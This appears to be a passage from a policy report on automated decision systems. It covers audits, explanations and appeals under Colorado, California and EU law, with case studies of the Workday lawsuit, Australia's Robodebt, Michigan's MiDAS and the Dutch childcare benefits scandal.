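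Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to run risk programmes, assess the impact of their systems and test for discrimination. Its replacement, signed in May 2026, drops those duties, according to National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026), and instead requires companies to explain individual decisions to the people they affect. An explanation of one decision does not show an applicant whether women are rejected more often than equally qualified men. According to another National Law Review article, the records companies must now keep will make such patterns easier to find. That may be true for a regulator with access to all of the records, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

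The EU has made it easier, but not compulsory, to test software for bias. To find out whether software disadvantages an ethnic group, a company needs data on people's ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that only providers of high-risk systems previously had permission to use such data to detect and correct bias, and that an amendment now in force widens this permission. Companies may use the data only when strictly necessary and after considering whether other data would do. They must also limit access to it and delete it promptly.

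Outsiders can sometimes run tests without seeing personal data. Amsterdam ran Lighthouse Reports' code on its own records and returned only totals, though the journalists had to trust the city's figures. European data protection authorities plan a joint action on recruitment in 2027.

In a closely watched case, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 instead of the employers that had rejected him. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that use Workday's recruiting software and received only rejections, one at about 1:30 on a weekend morning. Workday replied that it only supplies software, much as SCHUFA had argued about credit scores. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue, partly on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent, as Financial Express' *Job application rejected at 1:30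 AM* reports.

On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed most of the amended claims to proceed and dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds (Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026)). The claims under California law can include applicants and jobs in other states. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the plaintiffs say Workday built and ran the screening tools from California.

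Workday denies the allegations. In *The claims in the suit are false*, it told ITPro that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Lin had already dismissed the charge of deliberate discrimination, which this defense would answer well. The plaintiffs now argue that features such as gaps in employment act as proxies for disability.

No court has decided whether the software unlawfully disadvantaged anyone. Mobley's rejections alone are weak evidence, since someone with a 1% chance at each of 100 jobs would be rejected from all of them 37% of the time. The case will probably depend on selection rates in the records of Workday and its customers.

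### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory audits is that usually only the company has enough records to see a pattern of unfair treatment, and it has good reason not to look for evidence against itself. New York's law at least made some companies publish figures that researchers could examine.

The arguments against these audits are cost and false reassurance. A firm with 30 applicants a year would pay for a ratio that mostly reflects chance. A company that has passed may stop looking for bias, even if the auditor measured the wrong cut-off or excluded most of the applicants. Vendors already advertise their audits as reassurance. One wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

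New York's record is stronger evidence against the design of its law than against audits in general. A better law would define the software it covers by what the software does, so that employers could not exempt themselves. It would also require audits to use the real cut-off and report how much data is missing. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that the regulator run a public archive of audits, because employers have overwritten old audits with new ones. The duty to audit would fit large vendors best, since they have enough applicants for reliable figures. Any large employer that sets its own cut-off would also do a check.

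Audits should also include the people who use the software. At Jobindex, the software's top recommendations would fail the four-fifths rule, but the choices recruiters made after viewing the list and doing their own searches would pass. An audit of the software alone would have missed the recruiters' contribution, just as an audit of Smart Check alone would have missed the bias of Amsterdam's caseworkers.

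## Notice, explanation and appeal

An audit may show that hiring software rejects too many women, but it does not reverse any of those rejections. Someone who receives a wrong decision usually has to challenge it alone, in five steps.

| Step | What the person needs | Where it tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn that software played a part | The only notice is a line on a website |
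| Reasons | To know which facts led to the result | The reasons are generic, or the company calls them a trade secret |
| Correction | To fix wrong data | The data are right, but the conclusion drawn from them is wrong |
| Review | To reach a person who can change the outcome | The reviewer looks only at what the software produced |
| Compensation | To recover what the mistake cost | The refund arrives years later and leaves out the lost home |

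Failing at one step usually ends the attempt, so the losses compound. If each of the five steps works for 70% of the wronged people who reach it, about 17% get through all five, compared with about 59% if each step works for 90%.

In the 2010s, public agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it. Most of these people got their money back only after journalists, lawyers or politicians took up the case.

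### Australia's averaged debts

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records show only a yearly total. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services spread that total evenly, often over all 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported while on benefits, the department treated the difference as undeclared earnings.

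Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the A$13,000 over the full year gives A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, averaging produces an apparent overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or a debt of A$2,600, when the person owes nothing.

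Averaging works only for people with steady pay, which few people on benefits have. An expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry explained in The Conversation that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. Under the new scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt, in some cases with payslips from 2010–11. If they didn't reply, the department used the averaged figure. This let the department increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Some people could not answer the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department was supposed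 to exempt or help vulnerable people, but the markers identifying them often lapsed.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, estimates that the department raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The department pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

People who appealed often won, but their wins didn't help anyone else. The appeals tribunal repeatedly struck down debts based on averaging. It did not publish these first-level decisions, and the department did not challenge them at the next level, where a ruling would have been public. Heavy criticism had begun by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. The department kept going until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case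 in the Federal Court.

According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. The settlement included refunds and A$112 million in compensation, which would come to less than A$300 for each of the 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The software only did division, so it would be wrong to blame a model for this. The law required the department to assess income fortnight by fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not meet that requirement. Officials and ministers went ahead anyway, and removed staff from the step where someone would have looked at a payslip.

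### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and also accused people of lying. Its $47 million system, MiDAS, began deciding fraud cases by itself in October 2013, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. MiDAS compared claimants' weekly reports with their employers' quarterly pay records, and sometimes spread a quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. When the two didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If no reply came within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud.

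Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. The agency also ran MiDAS on old claims, some from 2007, so people had to account for weeks six years in the past.

A claimant found guilty could owe the original sum plus a penalty of four times as much, so a $1,000 discrepancy could become a $5,000 debt before interest. According to the lawsuit described by State of Michigan (2022), the state seized wages and tax refunds without due process to collect these debts. Michigan Building Trades reports that claimants said they had virtually no way to fight the accusations, and that some families lost their homes or went bankrupt.

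The system wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, and its error rate reached 93% for findings that no person had reviewed, according to University of Michigan (2024). A fuller state review later put the error rate at about 85% for the 40,195 findings the computer made alone and 44% for the 22,589 in which staff were involved. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much they helped. But if 44% of the fraud findings involving staff were wrong, the agency was not reviewing them meaningfully.

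The agency ended the automatic findings in 2015 and announced $20.8 million in refunds in 2017. Victims who also wanted compensation had to sue, and the state fought them up to Michigan's Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that they could claim it. The state then settled for $20 million. The settlement covered only people whose money the state first took after a certain date, so it excluded some whom the agency had wrongly accused (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the case began.

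The system's design is more to blame here, because it treated silence as proof of intent to deceive. But officials chose that rule, and state law set the fourfold penalty that made it ruinous. The University of Michigan also lists raising revenue among the reasons for building MiDAS, and an agency that hopes to earn money from fraud penalties has little reason to look for false accusations.

### Officials in the loop in the Netherlands

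The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which made Amsterdam so careful about its own welfare model, is harder to explain as a failure of automation because officials made the decisions.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score childcare allowance applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials then examined the claims with the highest scores, according to the AI Incident Database. They did not know why a claim had scored high, and they were often quick to mark it as fraudulent.

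The tax authority read the law on recovering the allowance as all or nothing. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered 80% of it, and the parents could prove only €9,500 of the cost. They would have to repay the whole €8,000, when a proportional rule would make them repay €400. The tax authority also denied many parents a payment plan after deciding that they had acted on purpose or with gross negligence.

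Appeals failed because the courts read the law the same way. The Raad van State, the highest administrative court, upheld rulings against parents for years and changed its position only in October 2019. The head of the Dutch data protection authority called the court's earlier rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks of using algorithms* reports that tens of thousands of families fell into debt and that the authorities took more than a thousand children into care.

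With a fair model and the same recovery rule, the authority would still have ruined families over small discrepancies, but fewer of them would have been families with foreign nationality. Under a proportional rule, the family above would have lost €400 even with the biased model. So the law, as officials and judges applied it, explains most of the size of the harm, and the model helps to explain who suffered it. The model doesn't explain every case, though, because investigators found some families through their childcare agency instead of a score. BTW Media warns against treating the regulator's findings about nationality data as a finding about every individual file.

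Compensating victims has led to new errors. The government offered a standard payment of €30,000 so that victims would not have to wait while staff reconstructed old files. In June 2026, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relayed a report, based on seven insiders and internal documents, that at least 20,000 people who received such payments had not been victims. Those payments would total at least €600 million. A compensation scheme can also include people who were not wronged and miss people who were. A government that can no longer tell who was wronged has to choose between paying too many people and making real victims prove their case again.

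### What an explanation must contain

Parents and benefit claimants in all three cases struggled to find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. EU law is now fairly clear about what people in that position should be told, as a result of a dispute over a phone contract.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that the agency had failed to give her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. CK asked a second court to enforce the decision, and that court asked the EU's top court what the agency had to do.

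CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's own summary of its ruling in case C-203/22, sets out the answer:

- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

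In CK's case, an adequate explanation might be, to invent an example, that the agency's records showed she had lived at her current address for two months, and that she would have passed if they had shown two years. If she has lived there for six years, she knows at once what to correct. A list of 40 variables and their weights would be more complete but much less useful to her.

One weakness of this kind of explanation is that several changes might each have reversed the result, and the company chooses which to mention. It also can't show whether the rule is fair. Time at an address may be a proxy for recent immigration, and an applicant can't see that from her own file. With a language model, a change of wording alone may change the answer, so the company would have to run the altered file many times and report how often the result changed.

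Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, could argue that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country may not pass a law that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This seems a sensible compromise because someone independent can check the claim of secrecy. But the process is slow, and few people would go to court over a €10 phone contract, so the ruling will probably help most where regulators apply it without waiting for complaints.

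### Colorado's thirty days and California's choice

The EU right depends on a person asking, but in Colorado the company must act without being asked. Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company that uses software to materially influence a consequential decision must, within 30 days of a refusal, describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and explain the person's rights. If it withholds a trade secret, it must tell the person that it has done so.

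The person can then correct inaccurate data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". This exception matters in cases like Robodebt, where the income data were mostly right but the department drew the wrong conclusions from them. Victims of such a scheme need a review of the decision, because correcting the data would not fix it.

Colorado's definition of a review is strong. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. But the company has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that, under rules the state adopted on 19 November, a company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. Relevant factors include the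 possible harm, the cost, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available.

Cost should rarely be a good excuse for not offering a review. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications for $300 loans, and each review costs $20. Reviewing every refusal would cost $2 million, which might exceed the lender's profit on the loans. But if the lender reviews refusals only on request, and 1% of the refused applicants ask, the reviews would cost $20,000.

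An August draft, described by Byte Back (2026), would have presumed that a review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing. It would also have barred reviewers from using automated tools for the review. An October draft would have required companies to pause the refusal, where possible, while they corrected the data, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The pause is valuable because a tenant gains very little from a successful challenge if the flat has already gone to someone else.

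In California, from January 2027, a business that automates a significant decision must let people either opt out beforehand or appeal afterwards to a person who can overturn the result. The business chooses which to offer. People can also ask how the software processed their information and what output it produced about them (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Most businesses will probably choose appeals because they are likely to leave staff with fewer cases. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the software refuses 2,000. If 5% of applicants opt out, staff must decide 500 cases, but if 5% of those refused appeal, staff must review only 100.

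An opt-out helps people who already know that software tends to misjudge them, such as someone with an irregular income. Everyone else has to guess whether they should opt out. People appeal after they know the result, so they can better judge whether they need to, but an appeal process doesn't help anyone who gives up instead of using it.

| | EU | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice beforehand | Company must disclose automated decisions | A prominent public notice is enough | Prominent notice when the business collects the data |
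| Reasons | On request | Within 30 days of a refusal | On request |
| Human review | On request, where a contract or consent allows automation | On request, if commercially reasonable | Appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out |
| Who can enforce | Regulators, and the person in court | Attorney general only | State authorities only |

Enforcement is the weakest part of Colorado's law. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay enforcement further. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has until about 17 December to ask the court to block the law, and if it does, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that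 request.

Neither state's rules would have covered a scheme like MiDAS. California's don't apply to government agencies. Colorado's act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that, according to the attorney general's department, the act does not apply to state and local governments. The act also excludes fraud prevention, so a company could suspend people on suspicion of fraud, as Uber did, without having to explain why. A detailed explanation can teach fraudsters what to avoid, which is a reason to limit what the company discloses but not to deny the person a review.

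EU law applies to public agencies, but it would have given the Dutch parents limited help. Officials had examined their files, so the tax authority could argue that no decision was solely automated.

### Forty corrected, 960 left

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 benefit claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the 1,000 wronged people appeal and 80% of those win, the agency reverses 40 of the wrongful refusals and leaves the other 960 in place.

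Appeals alone can be a misleading guide to the error rate. The true share of mistaken refusals here is 10%. If nobody else appeals, the 80% success rate suggests that most refusals are mistaken, while the 40 reversals among 10,000 refusals suggest an error rate of 0.4%. An agency defending its software will naturally prefer the lower figure.

The share of errors that appeals correct is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate, here 5% × 80%, or 4%. A tribunal that upheld every appeal would correct only ten more refusals, whereas doubling the appeal rate would correct 40 more. Even at 18%, the rate at which patients challenged the American nursing-facility denials described earlier, 856 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals would stand. Laws that focus on the quality of the reviewer, as Colorado's does, therefore improve a stage of the process that most wronged people never reach.

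Appeals can also favour people who are good at paperwork. Suppose half of the 1,000 have a degree, and 8% of that half appeal, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall rate is still 5%, but the agency corrects 32 errors in the first group and eight in the second. The outcome after appeals would then be unfair even if the software treated the two groups fairly.

Some obstacles are easy to remove. An agency could enclose a pre-filled appeal form with the refusal letter, accept appeals by phone, and keep paying existing claimants until it has heard their case. Continued payments would cost money, because people who expect to lose would also appeal. This is the same trade-off as with the Child Benefit suspensions.

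### Who should look for the mistakes

There is a good case that the agency should look for its own errors instead of waiting for victims to complain. It holds all the files and knows the rule it applied, while each claimant sees only one letter. It also saves money when wrongful refusals go unchallenged. If each is worth £1,000, the 960 that go uncorrected save the agency £960,000, so relying on complaints gives it a financial reason to make complaining difficult.

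The random checks described earlier would be cheap by comparison. Checking 300 of the 10,000 refusals at £20 each would cost £6,000 and should turn up about 30 wrongful ones, nearly as many as the appeals corrected. Finding the causes of these mistakes could help more people than correcting the 30 cases alone. If 18 of the 30 came from assigning income to the wrong months, the agency could search all 10,000 files for that fault and correct about 600 refusals.

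The main objection to these checks is that the claimant often knows something the agency doesn't. Staff who checked a Robodebt debt by repeating the income averaging would have confirmed it every time. That is a reason to contact the person during the check, which recipients of averaged debts needed in the first place. A second objection is privacy, since people who were content with a decision may not want an official to reopen their file. The agency could promise to use the checks only to correct refusals and debts, never to take money back.

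Claimants should still carry some of the burden of proof. Someone applying for a benefit has the payslips, and it is reasonable to expect them to send them. Taking money back is different, especially years later, because the person had no reason to keep the evidence and the state is making the accusation. If nobody can prove what happened in such a case, the state should bear the loss. It will fail to recover some real debts, but it can estimate and budget for that loss, unlike a household that receives an unexpected demand for A$2,600.

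Agencies can't be the only ones checking, however. The Australian department went ahead with averaging despite legal advice against it, so it might have ignored an internal check too. Independent appeals are needed to overrule an agency that is sure it is right, and their rulings have to benefit people who did not appeal. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions. A stricter version would require an agency that loses an appeal either to challenge the ruling or to reopen every case it decided the same way. Tribunal members were already rejecting averaged debts in 2017, so under that rule the department would have had to defend the method in public or abandon it about two years earlier.
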